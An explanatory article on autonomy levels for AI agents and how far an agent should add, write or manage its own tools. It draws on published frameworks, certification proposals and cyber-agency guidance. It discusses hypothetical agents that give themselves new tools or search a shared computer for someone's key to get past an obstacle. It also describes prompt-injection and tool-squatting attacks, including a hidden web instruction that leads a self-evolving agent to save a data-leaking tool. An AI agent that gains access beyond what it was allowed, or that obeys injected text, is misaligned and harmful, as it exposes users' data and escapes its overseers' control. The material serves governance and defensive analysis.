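# Levels of autonomy for AI agents, and how far an agent should manage its own toolset

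## What a toolset is and the ways an agent can come by one

An AI agent is a software system that contains one or more AI models and takes actions in an environment, such as a web browser, a company's database or a programmer's files. It acts through tools, which are software it can call to fetch information or change something outside the model. Its toolset is all the tools it can call at a given time, with the permissions attached to them. An agent with a search engine and a calculator can look things up and do sums, and it can also move money if it is connected to a payment system.

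A developer can choose an agent's tools before it starts work, and the toolset then stays the same until the developer edits it. Several companies now offer software that lets an agent search for tools and switch them on during a task, and researchers have built agents that write new tools. People disagree about how much of this an agent should do on its own.

The word "agent" has no settled definition. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) use it for the whole compound system, not just the model. By this definition, gaining a tool changes the agent even if the model stays the same. Feng et al. call whoever issues the initial request the user. The user is usually a person but can be another agent. For example, a chatbot that passes a medical question to a specialist agent is the specialist's user.

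### One tool call, step by step

A language model produces text and nothing else. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers from the company that makes the Claude models, describes how other software turns that text into action. Take a question about the weather:

1. The application sends the model the user's question and a list of tools. Each entry on the list gives a tool's name, a description of what it does and the inputs it accepts.
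2. Instead of answering, the model outputs a structured request: the tool `weather_current`, with the location "San Francisco" and imperial units. Then it stops.
3. The application reads the request, runs the tool and gets back a result, say 68°F and partly cloudy.
4. The application sends the conversation to the model again, with the result added.
5. The model writes its answer or outputs another request, in which case the cycle repeats.

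For a few tools, including web search, Anthropic's own servers carry out steps 3 and 4, but the model itself still runs nothing. It receives only the descriptions and results of the developer's tools, not their code, so it has to choose largely based on what each tool's author wrote about it.

Every call passes through ordinary software before it takes effect, so that software can refuse it. A permission is a rule about which calls go through. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, an allow rule lets a call run without approval, an ask rule makes the program stop and ask the user, and a deny rule blocks the call. The program checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and acts on the first match, so an allow rule can't make an exception to a deny rule. A deny rule can cover a whole tool, which the model then no longer sees, or only some uses of it. For example, a rule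 against commands that begin with `rm`, which deletes files, leaves the rest of the command line available. Claude Code enforces these rules, not the model, so a written instruction such as "do not delete anything" affects what the model attempts but not what the program allows.

Counting an agent's tools is a poor way to judge how much it can do, because permissions matter as much as the list of tools and some tools are far broader than others. An agent that can only read a customer database may use the same tool as one that can rewrite it. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), points to agents whose main tool is a computer with a browser. Such an agent can do anything a person can do by scrolling, clicking and typing.

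### MCP and skills

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to servers that offer tools. In MCP's *Architecture overview*, the host is the AI application, such as a chat program or code editor, and a server is a program that runs on the user's machine or elsewhere. The host creates a client for each server to maintain the connection. The client sends the request `tools/list` to get the server's list of tools, and `tools/call` to run one of them. The host merges the lists from all its servers into a single registry for the model. When a server's tools change, the server can notify subscribed clients, which typically fetch the new list. The MCP specification also allows the list to vary with the authorization in a request. The tools on a server may therefore change after a person has approved it, without any action by the agent or its user.

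A skill is a folder of instructions, often with code, that an agent loads to do a kind of task. Anthropic developed the format and released it as an open standard called Agent Skills. The folder must contain a file called `SKILL.md` with a name, a description and the instructions, and it may also contain scripts, templates and reference documents. When the agent starts, it loads only the names and descriptions of its skills. If a task matches a description, the agent reads the full instructions and follows them, running the bundled code where needed. A skill that holds only text changes how an agent uses the tools it already has, but one that holds a script brings in outside code, so it is sensible to apply the same controls to it as to a new tool.

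### What "managing a toolset" covers

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) remark in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, a survey of agents built on large language models, that people often use terms such as "tool use" and "tool retrieval" loosely. Their notation helps distinguish the operations. They write the tools available to an agent as an inventory *D*. At each step the agent either finishes with an answer or picks a pair (*d*, *u*), where *d* is a tool from *D* and *u* is the set of arguments to call it with.

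Choosing among given tools means picking *d*. Every agent with more than one tool does this, and *D* stays as it was.

Searching a larger pool also leaves *D* unchanged and affects only which part of it the model can see. This is useful because tool descriptions take up room in the text that a model reads before it can begin. Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, the documentation for one such search function, says that the descriptions in a typical set-up with five servers take up about 55,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), and that Claude gets worse at picking the right tool when it has more than 30 to 50 to choose from. With the search function on, the model starts with a search tool and perhaps a few others. It sends a query, gets back up to five matches by default, and only then sees their full definitions. These are a vendor's figures for its own product, but the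 problem is general.

Installing a tool is different in kind because it adds to *D* a tool that already existed elsewhere. Writing a tool adds a new one, and removing a tool takes it out of *D*. Docker's *MCP Catalog Tool*, part of the company's agent program, lets the agent enable and disable servers as it works. Removal is mostly harmless, although an agent that can drop any tool could drop one that its owners want it to use.

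An agent might also change its own permissions. *D* can then keep the same members while the surrounding software lets through pairs (*d*, *u*) that it used to block. When a user of Claude Code approves a shell command with "don't ask again", the program saves the new rule in a settings file inside the project's `.claude` folder. Programming agents routinely edit files and could edit this one too, so Anthropic treats the folder as a protected path. Claude Code does not automatically approve writes there, except in a mode that skips permission prompts and in some planning sessions where that mode is available.

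### Five arrangements

Depending on who performs these operations, an agent can come by its tools in roughly five ways.

- **(a) People choose every tool.** A developer or user lists the tools one by one, and the agent calls what is on the list.
- **(b) People choose a large pool and the agent searches it.** Anthropic's search function works like this. The pool can hold up to 10,000 searchable tools, but the developer has to supply a definition for each, and a search result that points to a tool without one produces an error.
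- **(c) The agent asks for a tool and a person adds it.** Feng, McDonald and Zhang describe a research agent that wants to use an analysis tool which requires an access key. It asks the user for the key, and if the user has none to give, it reworks the analysis to do without. Among released products, Anthropic's suggested connectors come close: they are recommendations, in the chat, of outside services relevant to the user's task.
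- **(d) The agent adds tools itself from a catalogue that people have vetted.** With Docker's *Dynamic MCP*, an experimental feature, an agent can search a catalogue of MCP servers during a conversation and connect to the ones it wants. The full catalogue has more than 300. An organisation can instead define its own, with only the servers it approves, and Docker then confines the agent's search to that list.
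- **(e) The agent finds, installs or writes tools from open sources, unprompted.** Nobody has checked the tool before the agent takes it up, and nobody asked the agent to look. Xu and colleagues describe a research system, Test-Time Tool Evolution, that writes new tools and checks them while it works on a problem, which is the tool-writing half of this arrangement.

The order is meant to make the explanation easier to follow, and no standard defines it. A single agent can fall under several letters at once. For example, it may choose its search tools freely but need a person to add a payment tool. The order is also not a ranking by danger, since an agent under (a) whose one tool is an unrestricted computer can do far more damage than an agent under (d) with a catalogue of read-only weather and map services.

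Options (b) and (d) are also more alike than they seem, since in both cases people set the outer boundary on which tools the agent can use. Under (b), the developer has already connected every tool in the pool, and searching only makes a tool visible to the agent, whereas under (d) the agent makes a new connection, possibly to a company the user has never dealt with.

Zapier, a company that links apps to one another, offers both ends of this range in one product. Its MCP server gives an agent access to more than 10,000 apps, each with a set of actions such as sending a Slack message or finding an email. The server has two modes. In managed mode, which is arrangement (a), a person picks the actions on Zapier's website, each action becomes one tool, and the agent cannot enable others. The person can also lock fields so that, for example, a message always goes to the same channel.

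In agentic mode, the default for most new servers, the agent gets 16 permanent functions for handling tools. Zapier first enables actions for the apps the user has already connected, and the agent then manages actions by itself. If the user asks for a message in an app that is not yet connected, the agent finds a suitable action, enables it, and then prompts the user to connect the app. This is (d) for actions and something like (c) for apps. The user therefore makes few decisions, but each is broad, because connecting an app lets the agent use any action Zapier offers for it, including ones the user never had in mind. On some accounts, the agent can also write a new action in code when no existing one fits. Zapier runs that code in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the code can reach, though the code has authenticated access to the app concerned. This is a step towards (e),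 within limits that Zapier sets.

### Agency and autonomy

Calling an agent in Zapier's agentic mode "more autonomous" than one in managed mode combines two properties that Feng, McDonald and Zhang separate, autonomy and agency. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and they divide it into five levels. Agency is the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, and a small toolset restricts that capacity.

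The paper gives the example of an agent whose only tool is a calculator. It cannot browse the web or do much else, so its agency is low. But its autonomy is high if it runs in the background all day, processing large volumes of sums with nobody watching. An agent that has many tools but stops to ask its user for feedback before going on has more agency and less autonomy. The paper calls agency and autonomy "distinct levers for agent governance" because a developer can set either without changing the other.

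IMDA draws a parallel distinction for companies. An agent's action-space is the range of actions it can take, which depends on its tools and the permissions on them. Its autonomy is the degree to which it can decide how to act towards a goal, which depends on its instructions and on how much humans are involved. IMDA illustrates the combinations with a software engineering agent:

| | Smaller action-space | Larger action-space |
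|---|---|---|
| **Less autonomy** | Lists file directories, needs approval to read a specific file, cannot write files or use the web | Browses the web, reads and changes files, but only with human approval at each step or under a fixed procedure |
| **More autonomy** | Searches and reads any file to diagnose a fault, cannot write files or reach external systems | Browses the web, writes code, runs tests and deploys the result independently |

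The two pairs of terms do not match exactly. An auditor could write down an agent's action-space from a configuration file, but agency also involves forming intentions, and a better model with the same tools might have more of it. The difference hardly matters for toolsets, because a new tool that works both enlarges the action-space and removes a restriction on agency.

Both distinctions work best when the toolset is fixed. Feng, McDonald and Zhang explain their levels using an agent with a predefined set of tools, and they vary only the user's role. Suppose the developer of the calculator agent lets it install tools without asking the user. The developer has made a decision only about autonomy. In the first week the agent just does sums. In the second week it needs current exchange rates, so it adds a web browser, and later it may add a tool that writes to the company's accounts. The agent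 has then raised its own agency well above the level the developer set.

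## How the Levels of Autonomy framework classifies toolset management

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang argue that autonomy is a design decision, because a developer can choose how much an agent involves its user for a given set of capabilities and environment. The developer might require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a weak one work alone on a narrow, simple task. They dispute the assumption that autonomy increases automatically as models improve.

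The scale has five levels, L1 to L5, each named after the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The "consultant" at L3 is therefore the person the agent consults, not the agent.

### The five levels

Feng, McDonald and Zhang compare the levels by showing how an agent at each one would handle the same request. A user wants help working out how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The agent has a model that can operate a graphical interface, and four tools: interface navigation, web browsing, code execution and document writing. It works on an ordinary computer shared with the user.

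At L1 the user plans the research and does most of it. The agent suggests queries when she opens a search engine, offers to complete her code when she opens an editor, and summarises a report if she asks. It may propose an action but needs her approval to take it. She decides matters of judgement, such as which data source to trust.

An L2 agent drafts a plan that the user edits directly, and the two divide the work. In the example, the user gives the agent the reports to read and keeps the data analysis for herself. Both record their findings in a shared document. When the agent reaches a paywalled article, it tells her, and she decides to skip it. She can take over any part of the agent's work at any time, and control can also pass back to the agent.

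From L3 upwards, the agent leads. It plans the work, does most of it, and asks the user for her knowledge and preferences along the way. She can comment, pause the agent or have it redo a step, but she may not be able to take over or edit its output herself. Much therefore depends on whether the agent asks the right questions at the right time.

An L4 agent turns to the user only when it can't resolve something alone, such as a failure, a missing password or an action serious enough to need her approval. She can list in advance which actions need her approval. An L3 agent asks her what she wants from the final report, whereas an L4 agent chooses a format, such as a casual document in bullet points, and asks her to confirm it. People who only confirm things tend to stop reading them. Feng, McDonald and Zhang leave open how to prevent this and how an agent can reliably tell which actions are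 consequential.

At L5 the user can read the activity logs and switch the agent off, but can't give it input or change its course. Feng, McDonald and Zhang suspect that the risks of L5 agents outweigh the benefits in most cases, because small errors compound over many steps. They make an exception for closed environments, where mistakes can't affect the outside world, and for material so complex that a user's contributions would make the result worse.

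The Levels of Autonomy paper also places real systems on its scale, based on public releases and demonstrations up to June 2025. It puts Microsoft Copilot at L1, OpenAI's Operator at L2, Google's Gemini Deep Research at L3, the programming agent Devin at L4, and two research systems, Voyager and The AI Scientist, at L5. These placements are useful illustrations but too old to be a guide to current products.

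### What the levels say about tools

All five versions of the example use the same model, tools and environment, so the scale measures how an agent works with a toolset that someone has already chosen. Feng, McDonald and Zhang list the controls an agent must have at each level, but none of those controls covers who may change the toolset.

The framework does mention tools when it describes agents getting stuck. In the L4 version of the example, the research agent asks its user for an access key and does without the tool if it gets none. The L3 agent also asks for sign-in details that only the user has.

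The L5 agent has nobody to ask. When it meets an obstacle, it keeps trying solutions until one works, or it changes its approach to avoid the obstacle. If the obstacle is a missing tool, changing its approach is mostly harmless, since the agent makes do with what it has. Trying solutions could mean finding a different tool, writing one, or searching the shared computer for somebody's key. These differ greatly in risk, but the description of L5 fits them all. A fixed list of four tools doesn't rule them out either, because one of the four is code execution, which the agent can use to download more code.

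### The five roles applied to changes in the toolset

The five roles can also classify toolset management, according to the role the user plays when the toolset changes. Feng, McDonald and Zhang do not apply them this way, so the extension described here is more open to dispute than their own definitions. It gives each agent a task level for how it does its work and a toolset level for how its toolset changes.

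Arrangement (a), where people choose every tool, is L1. In arrangement (b), the agent searches a large pool of tools that people have connected. Searching doesn't change the toolset, so (b) has no toolset level of its own and only the task level applies.

None of the five arrangements corresponds to L2. An L2 arrangement would be joint configuration, in which the user and the agent edit the same list of tools and the user can undo any of the agent's changes.

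Arrangement (c), where the agent asks for a tool and a person adds it, is L3 or L4. If the agent describes what it is missing and asks which of several tools the user would prefer, the user is a consultant (L3). If it has already picked a tool and asks only for approval or a key, the user is an approver (L4).

Arrangement (d), where the agent adds tools from a vetted catalogue, is L4 if each addition needs the user's approval. If the agent can add any tool in the catalogue without approval, it is L5, but only within the catalogue, because somebody decided beforehand what the catalogue would contain. Arrangement (e), where the agent finds, installs or writes tools from open sources unprompted, is L5 without that limit.

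Suppose that the user in the running example wants her report to cover hiring, and that the best source is a database of job adverts for which the agent has no tool. This invented case plays out differently at each toolset level, whatever the task level is:

| Toolset level | How the agent comes to have the tool | What the user can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| **L1, operator** | The agent reports that it can't reach the adverts. The user finds a connector, installs it and sets its permissions. | Decide everything, since no tool enters without her |
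| **L2, collaborator** | The agent adds a connector to a shared list. The user restricts it to reading and deletes an older tool. | Edit the list or take over the set-up at any time |
| **L3, consultant** | The agent compares three connectors, asks about her budget and privacy concerns, and installs the one that fits her answers. | State preferences and ask for a different choice |
| **L4, approver** | The agent picks a connector and asks for a yes and an access key. | Refuse, or set rules in advance about which tools need approval |
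| **L5, observer** | The agent installs a connector, or writes a program that collects adverts and keeps it for later. | Read about it in the log or switch the agent off |

The answer also depends on who counts as the user. Feng, McDonald and Zhang use the term for whoever issues the request, but in a company this is often not the person who set up the agent. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of what workers need from AI at work, notes that the person interacting with a system may not have chosen its autonomy level and may not be responsible for what it does. If an agent can add any tool from a company catalogue, its toolset level is L5 for the employee who gives it a task, but an administrator has approved every tool in that catalogue.

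The user can also be another agent, so a toolset level of L4 doesn't guarantee that a person approved new tools. If a specialist agent asks the agent that called it for a new tool and the calling agent approves, the specialist's toolset level is L4 even though no human has seen the request.

The toolset level also leaves out what the new tool can do. An agent that installs a weather service by itself and one that installs a payment system by itself are both at L5. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, supply a scale for this. They keep the five autonomy levels and add five levels of agency:

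1. The agent works only with the text it receives.
2. It has safe local tools, such as code in a sandbox.
3. It can read external sources but not change them.
4. It can make external changes that are cheap to undo, such as saving a draft.
5. It can make external changes that are costly to undo, such as a payment.

Safin and Balta hold that a new tool raises an agent's agency only if it lets the agent achieve something in its task that it couldn't before, so a second weather service normally wouldn't raise it. A company using both scales could let an agent add tools on its own as long as its agency stays at or below the third level, and require a person's approval for any tool that would raise it further.

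### Agents whose task level and toolset level differ

Some widely used products already combine a low toolset level with a high task level. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025 and graded them on the five levels. (Kevin Feng worked on both the index and the framework.) Chat assistants such as Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT mostly fall between L1 and L3, because they carry out one set of actions and wait for the next message. Browser agents reach L4 or L5, and users have little chance to intervene once the agent has started.

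Thirteen of the 30 are enterprise platforms, on which businesses build agents for their own workflows. Staufer and colleagues put the design process on these platforms at L1 to L2, because a person sets the triggers, actions and guardrails on a visual canvas, with AI help on eight of the platforms. After deployment, the agents often run at L3 to L5. An incoming email or a database change starts them, and no human is involved while they work. The index lists six platforms where this happens, including Microsoft Copilot Studio, n8n and OpenAI AgentKit.

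Choosing an agent's actions largely means choosing its toolset, so the typical deployed agent on these platforms would have a toolset level of L1 or L2 and a task level as high as L5. This is an inference, since Staufer and colleagues graded the design process as a whole without grading the choice of tools separately.

Staufer and colleagues apply the Levels of Autonomy framework to HubSpot Breeze, which lets a business build agents by filling in templates. The person building an agent works with the platform at L1 to L3 and decides which of the agent's actions will need approval. HubSpot requires approval by default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without it, and Staufer and colleagues put these at L5.

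In the reverse combination, a writing assistant might install a grammar checker without asking but change a sentence only after the writer accepts the change. Its toolset level would be L5 and its task level L1. The index has no figures on how common this combination is.

A single product can also operate at several task levels. Staufer and colleagues give the example of a chat program that is L1 in its ordinary mode and L3 to L5 in its "deep research" mode. They grade ChatGPT Agent at L2 to L4 and warn that users may not notice when a request leads to real actions on the web.

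The index also raises a doubt about L5, the top of the scale, where the only control the framework requires is an emergency off-switch. Of the 30 agents, 20 have a documented way to pause or stop them, but four that run autonomously (Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n) have none documented. Those four may still have a switch, though users who can't find it are hardly better off. Staufer and colleagues relied on public information, didn't test the products, and received substantive comments from only four developers.

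Proposals for governing agents differ on whether one autonomy level per agent is enough. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that write, defend and attack software, sets a separate maximum level for each class of action in each phase of a program's life. Changing the toolset could be one such class.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) gives the whole agent a single autonomy level and translates it into risk: L1 and L2 are low, L3 and L4 medium, and L5 high. It then scores the agent on twelve other dimensions, and a top score on any one of them is enough for a high rating overall. The paper's illustrative tool-using agent is at L3, so its autonomy level alone would suggest medium risk. It is rated high risk because its tools give it access to third-party systems and create many paths by which data can leave. The scores come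 from typical cases that Liu and colleagues made up, not from measurements, but they show how much risk an autonomy level can miss.

### Autonomy certificates

Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose autonomy certificates, which are digital documents that state the highest level at which an agent may operate. Each certificate applies to one technical specification (a particular model with particular prompts and tools) and one environment. The issuer is a third party, which could be a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company. The agent's metadata includes the certificate, so that other developers and agents can read it.

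This information would help developers who combine agents. A group of only L1 agents would wait for instructions. L5 agents might communicate with each other so little that people would struggle to steer the group or find its faults.

To get a certificate, the developer submits a working copy of the agent and an autonomy case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the agent operates at a certain level and no higher. The idea comes from safety cases, in which a developer argues that a system is safe in a particular setting. The issuer then runs private tests. If the results support the case, the issuer grants the certificate. Otherwise, it asks the developer to revise the agent or the case.

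Toolset management matters most for renewing a certificate, since any change to the agent's specification or environment can invalidate it. Feng, McDonald and Zhang give the example of a new tool that can manipulate a database. The tool creates new situations in which the agent may seek approval, and how the agent handles them has not been tested. The developer has to repeat the certification procedure, though it may go faster for a minor change.

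The rule works well for arrangement (a), since the person who changes the toolset knows about the change and can apply for renewal. An agent with a toolset level of L5 could invalidate its own certificate mid-task, perhaps several times a day, without its developer finding out. Other agents would keep reading a certificate for a toolset that no longer exists. Arrangement (a) isn't entirely safe either if some tools come from MCP servers, because the server operators can change those tools after the developer has chosen them.

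Under arrangement (d), an issuer would struggle to certify the agent for the whole catalogue at once, because the agent can combine the tools as it likes. A catalogue of 20 optional servers allows more than a million selections (2^20), and an issuer could test only a few of them. It would have to argue from the most dangerous combinations, which people may not recognise in advance. Feng, McDonald and Zhang do not discuss this problem. Liu and colleagues face a similar one, because they tell organisations to reassess an agent whenever its tooling changes. They acknowledge that their rating is a static snapshot, which may miss gradual change.

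### Assisted evaluation

The issuer of a certificate also needs a way to measure an agent's level. Ordinary benchmarks record how many tasks an agent completes, which says little about how much help it needs from its user. Feng, McDonald and Zhang therefore propose assisted evaluation, in which a standby user, either a human or another AI, helps the agent to a controlled degree:

1. The tester picks a set of tasks and a threshold *T*, for example 80% of the tasks completed.
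2. The agent works without any user. If it reaches *T*, it counts as L5.
3. If it falls short, it tries again with a user who only approves or rejects, as at L4.
4. If it still falls short, the user also gives advice and preferences, as at L3. The help increases in this way until the agent reaches *T*.
5. The tester reads the record of what the user did in the successful round and assigns a level.

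Going through every round is expensive, so the tester may start at the level she expects and move up or down from there.

In symbols, let *s*(ℓ) be the agent's score with the kind of help that is typical of level ℓ. The measured level is then the highest ℓ at which the score reaches the threshold:

*L* = max{ℓ : *s*(ℓ) ≥ *T*}

Apart from *T*, this formula contains only scores, so anything that improves the scores can raise the measured level. A new tool could well do this.

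An agent analyses data for its users and often gets the statistics wrong unless somebody advises it. It then installs a statistics tool on its own initiative. The threshold is 80%, which is an invented number.

| Help from the standby user | Score before the new tool | Score after the new tool |
|---|---|---|
| None (L5) | 58% | 83% |
| Approvals only (L4) | 66% | 85% |
| Advice and preferences (L3) | 84% | 91% |
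| **Measured level** | **L3** | **L5** |

Before the installation, the agent needs to consult its user to pass. Afterwards it passes in the first round, so its measured level rises from L3 to L5, even though no developer decided that it should work without its user. The result also depends heavily on the threshold *T*. At 90%, the agent with the new tool would still be at L3, and the agent without it would be at L2 or below.

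The jump happens only if the agent asks for advice but carries on when none comes. If the developer instead wrote the software so that the agent halts at certain points until a user answers, the agent would fail any round with no user present, however good its tools were, and its measured level would remain L3.

### Whether autonomy is independent of capability

Assisted evaluation can give an agent a different level of autonomy than the definition does. Feng, McDonald and Zhang define autonomy by how developers design an agent to operate, but the test measures the least help the agent needs. An agent that always consults its user but would do fine without her is at L3 by the definition and at L5 by the test.

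The framework's claim of independence is modest, however. It is only that a developer can set autonomy separately from capability and environment, even though both influence it. The invented agent doesn't refute this, because its developer can add a hard stop and bring it back to L3. But the developer first has to notice that something has changed, which is harder when the toolset changes by itself. Autonomy therefore stays independent only as long as a person or piece of software keeps it so.

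Safin and Balta argue that autonomy and agency are coupled in practice. People catch fewer of an agent's errors when it works more independently, so it can work reliably only if it has access to less. But a task that needs a person's approval with a weak model may be safe at L5 with a stronger one, because the stronger model makes too few errors to justify the checking.

One of Safin and Balta's worked examples is a public-sector system that sorts incoming documents and emails each to the responsible department. Its developers gave it an email tool, which let it act on documents as well as read them, and planned the oversight to match. At first, a specialist confirmed each email before it was sent. As the classifier became more accurate, the developers limited this check to uncertain cases, and the task level for the rest rose from L4 to L5. This resembles what happened to the invented agent,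 except that here people weighed the change and made it themselves. Safin and Balta publish no error rates, so readers can't check whether the developers were right.

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) give every agent two grades. The first is for what the agent is technically able to do. The second is for how much autonomy an organisation allows it after considering the possible damage, whether people can reverse it, and who is accountable. The second grade cannot exceed the first. Zheng and colleagues criticise Feng, McDonald and Zhang for offering no procedure to assess either an agent's capabilities or the consequences of a given level.

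Zheng and colleagues, who work at ExxonMobil, describe two of the company's systems, each of which runs one step below its upper bound. The first finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could pursue this goal alone, but it works under supervision because an unchecked repair can corrupt other data. The second helps engineers interpret reports from oil wells. It could carry out tasks, but it only advises because the wrong equipment is hard to remove once it is in a well.

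This separation explains the jump from L3 to L5. Assisted evaluation measures capability, while a certificate states what the agent may do. When the hypothetical agent installs its statistics tool, its measured capability rises to L5, but its permitted level stays at L3 until a person raises it. The explanation is useful only if something keeps the agent at its permitted level. For the data system, Zheng and colleagues mention limits on repeated steps, checks that pass the user's identity through to each tool, and audit records that nobody can alter. Still, the evidence consists of the company's own staff's accounts of two deployments, without data on how well they went.

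### Scales that grade the system

Most other scales of autonomy are based on the system rather than its user. Lassiter and Bent (2026) compare several in *Defining AI Agents*. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade an agent by how much it does without oversight, from automating a single task to automating all of them. Morris and colleagues grade it by the AI's role, from "tool" through "consultant" and "collaborator" to "expert" and "agent". Their consultant is a machine, whereas the consultant at L3 is a person. Mitchell and colleagues grade by how much of a program's operation the model controls. On scales like these, a new tool can raise an agent's grade if it lets the agent do more. Under Feng, McDonald and Zhang's definition, the level stays the same unless the user's role changes.

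The OECD has a four-step scale, which Lassiter and Bent also reproduce. At its third step, the system acts on its own unless a human steps in to stop it. Feng, McDonald and Zhang have no level quite like this. At their L4, the agent waits for approval, and at L5 the user can stop it only by switching it off entirely. For toolsets, the OECD's third step would describe an agent that announces a new connector an hour before installing it and goes ahead if no administrator objects. This saves people's time, but the agent also goes ahead if the administrator is asleep and hasn't seen the announcement.

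*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines a scale from A0 to A4 that includes limits on the agent's authority. At A2, an agent takes consequential actions only after a human or an equivalent external check has approved them. At A3, it takes them on its own within a "bounded authority envelope", and at A4 it can also pass limited authority to other agents. An agent that adds tools by itself from a vetted catalogue would fit A3, with the catalogue as the envelope, without an awkward qualifier such as "L5 inside the catalogue". Arrangement (e) has no obvious place on this scale because nobody has set a boundary for the agent.

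## The case for a toolset fixed by people

The view that people should fix an agent's toolset starts from least privilege, a security rule much older than AI agents. Under this rule, a program should get only the access its task needs, so that a fault or an intruder can do only limited damage. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists it as a design principle. The paper also defines a "prescript", a rule that somebody must follow before getting access. This gives a person the chance to judge whether the access is necessary, a step that an agent skips when it gives itself tools.

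On this view, the toolset can change as long as a person makes each change, or at least approves it. Arrangements (a) and (b) meet this condition, and so does (c), where the agent asks for a tool and a person adds it.

### What six cyber agencies recommend

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives an official version of the view. The centre wrote it with two American agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026) announced the guidance on 1 May.

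The six agencies tell organisations to restrict an agent to an approved list of tools and versions, and to verify regularly that these are secure. Versions matter because an update can make a safe tool unsafe. Each agent should have only the privileges its task requires, with credentials that expire when the task is done. Agents must not modify their own privileges. Designers or operators decide which actions need human approval, and they may not delegate that decision to the agent.

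In one of the guidance's invented scenarios, a company gives an agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts so that the agent can handle procurement smoothly. The company reviews these permissions only once, at the start. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, gains all of the agent's permissions, and uses them to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

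Letting the agent choose its own tools would give attackers more openings. The agencies warn of "squatting", in which an attacker publishes a malicious tool under a name similar to a legitimate tool's. They also warn that models tend to pick tools with persuasive descriptions, so an attacker may need little more than a persuasive description to get a malicious tool chosen.

The guidance clearly excludes arrangement (e), where the agent takes tools from open sources unprompted. It is less clear about (d), where the agent adds tools from a vetted catalogue. The agent complies if the catalogue counts as the approved list, but enabling a tool also gives the agent new access, which a strict reader could call modifying its own privileges. The agencies offer engineering judgement rather than measurements of how often such attacks succeed.

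### Consent and assurance

Five arguments support the view. Two of them, the arguments from consent and assurance, apply to any new tool, even one the agent uses once and discards.

A person who sets an agent to work consents only to what she knows it can do. A tool added later gives the agent a power she has not agreed to. With a payment tool, for example, it could spend her money. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners similarly say that companies should build in only components that the owner "fully understands and accepts the risks of".

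The first premise is doubtful, because a user could agree to an agent that picks its own tools, just as someone who hires a builder agrees to a new kitchen without approving a list of saws. Defenders of a fixed toolset can answer that, unlike a builder, an agent might gain access to the customer's bank account halfway through the job. This is fair, but it narrows the argument to tools whose effects would surprise the user, so an agent could still add a second weather service without fresh consent.

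The argument from assurance is that test results may no longer apply once an agent gains a tool. A test shows how one model behaves with certain tools, permissions and surroundings, and a new tool can change how the agent uses the old ones. An agent that can read private files may be safe, and so may one that can post to a public website, but an agent with both tools can publish the files. If an agent has *n* tools, adding one creates *n* new pairs to check. The agencies therefore want organisations to evaluate agents under changes in tools, models and access. For the same reason, a new tool can invalidate an autonomy certificate.

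Taken strictly, though, this argument would also undermine tests of an agent whose toolset nobody had changed. Websites change daily, and vendors update their models and tools, so results that held only for the exact configuration tested would be worthless within days. Some results must therefore carry over to similar configurations, and the dispute is about which changes are small enough for that. A person who adds a tool also creates a configuration the old tests didn't cover, but she can order new tests before the agent uses the tool.

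### Persistence, accumulation and self-reference

The other three arguments concern agents that keep what they acquire. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) give all three in detail in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*. They call an agent self-evolving if it decides when and what to change about itself, and if the changes are meant to improve its performance and last from one session to the next.

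They write the agent's state at step *t* as

θₜ = (Mₜ, Cₜ, Tₜ, Wₜ)

where M is the model, C the prompts and memory, T the tools and skills, and W the structure that connects them, which can include permission checks. The agent then updates itself by

θₜ₊₁ = f(θₜ, τₜ, rₜ)

where τ is the record of what the agent saw and did, and r is the feedback it received.

The argument from persistence depends on τ being an input to the update *f*. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read, such as a web page, and that text becomes part of τ. A static agent has no update, so a reset clears the attack. In a self-evolving agent, *f* can carry the attacker's text into θ, where it affects every later session.

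Suppose an agent collecting sales figures finds a page with a hidden instruction to make any program that downloads data also send a copy to a certain address. The agent writes such a program and saves it as a tool. A month later, it uses the tool on confidential figures for a different user, and the attacker gets a copy without having to do anything more. Lin and colleagues conclude that somebody who can only type messages to an agent can cause the kind of lasting corruption that would otherwise require tampering with its software before delivery. They report that all 40 attacks they tried on Hermes, an open-source self-evolving agent, persisted.

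However, the attack lasts because of storage. If an agent found a tool, used it for one task and then deleted it, the attack would end there. An agent with a fixed toolset may still have a memory or a folder of notes where a hidden instruction can survive. The argument therefore supports a ban on keeping unchecked tools more strongly than a ban on finding them.

One argument for a fixed toolset is that an agent managing its own tools can accumulate dangerous ones. Lin and colleagues describe four operations on an agent's tool library (create, select, refine and reuse), none of which deletes a tool. The agent keeps a tool because it helps with tasks, and its feedback may never show that the tool is also dangerous. A dangerous but useful tool therefore stays in the library, a result they call a "capability ratchet".

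Even if few new tools are flawed, the chance of having at least one flawed tool grows with the size of the library. As an illustration, if each new tool had a 1% chance of a serious flaw, independently of the others, the chance that a library of *n* tools contained at least one flawed tool would be 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 18% for 20 tools and 63% for 100.

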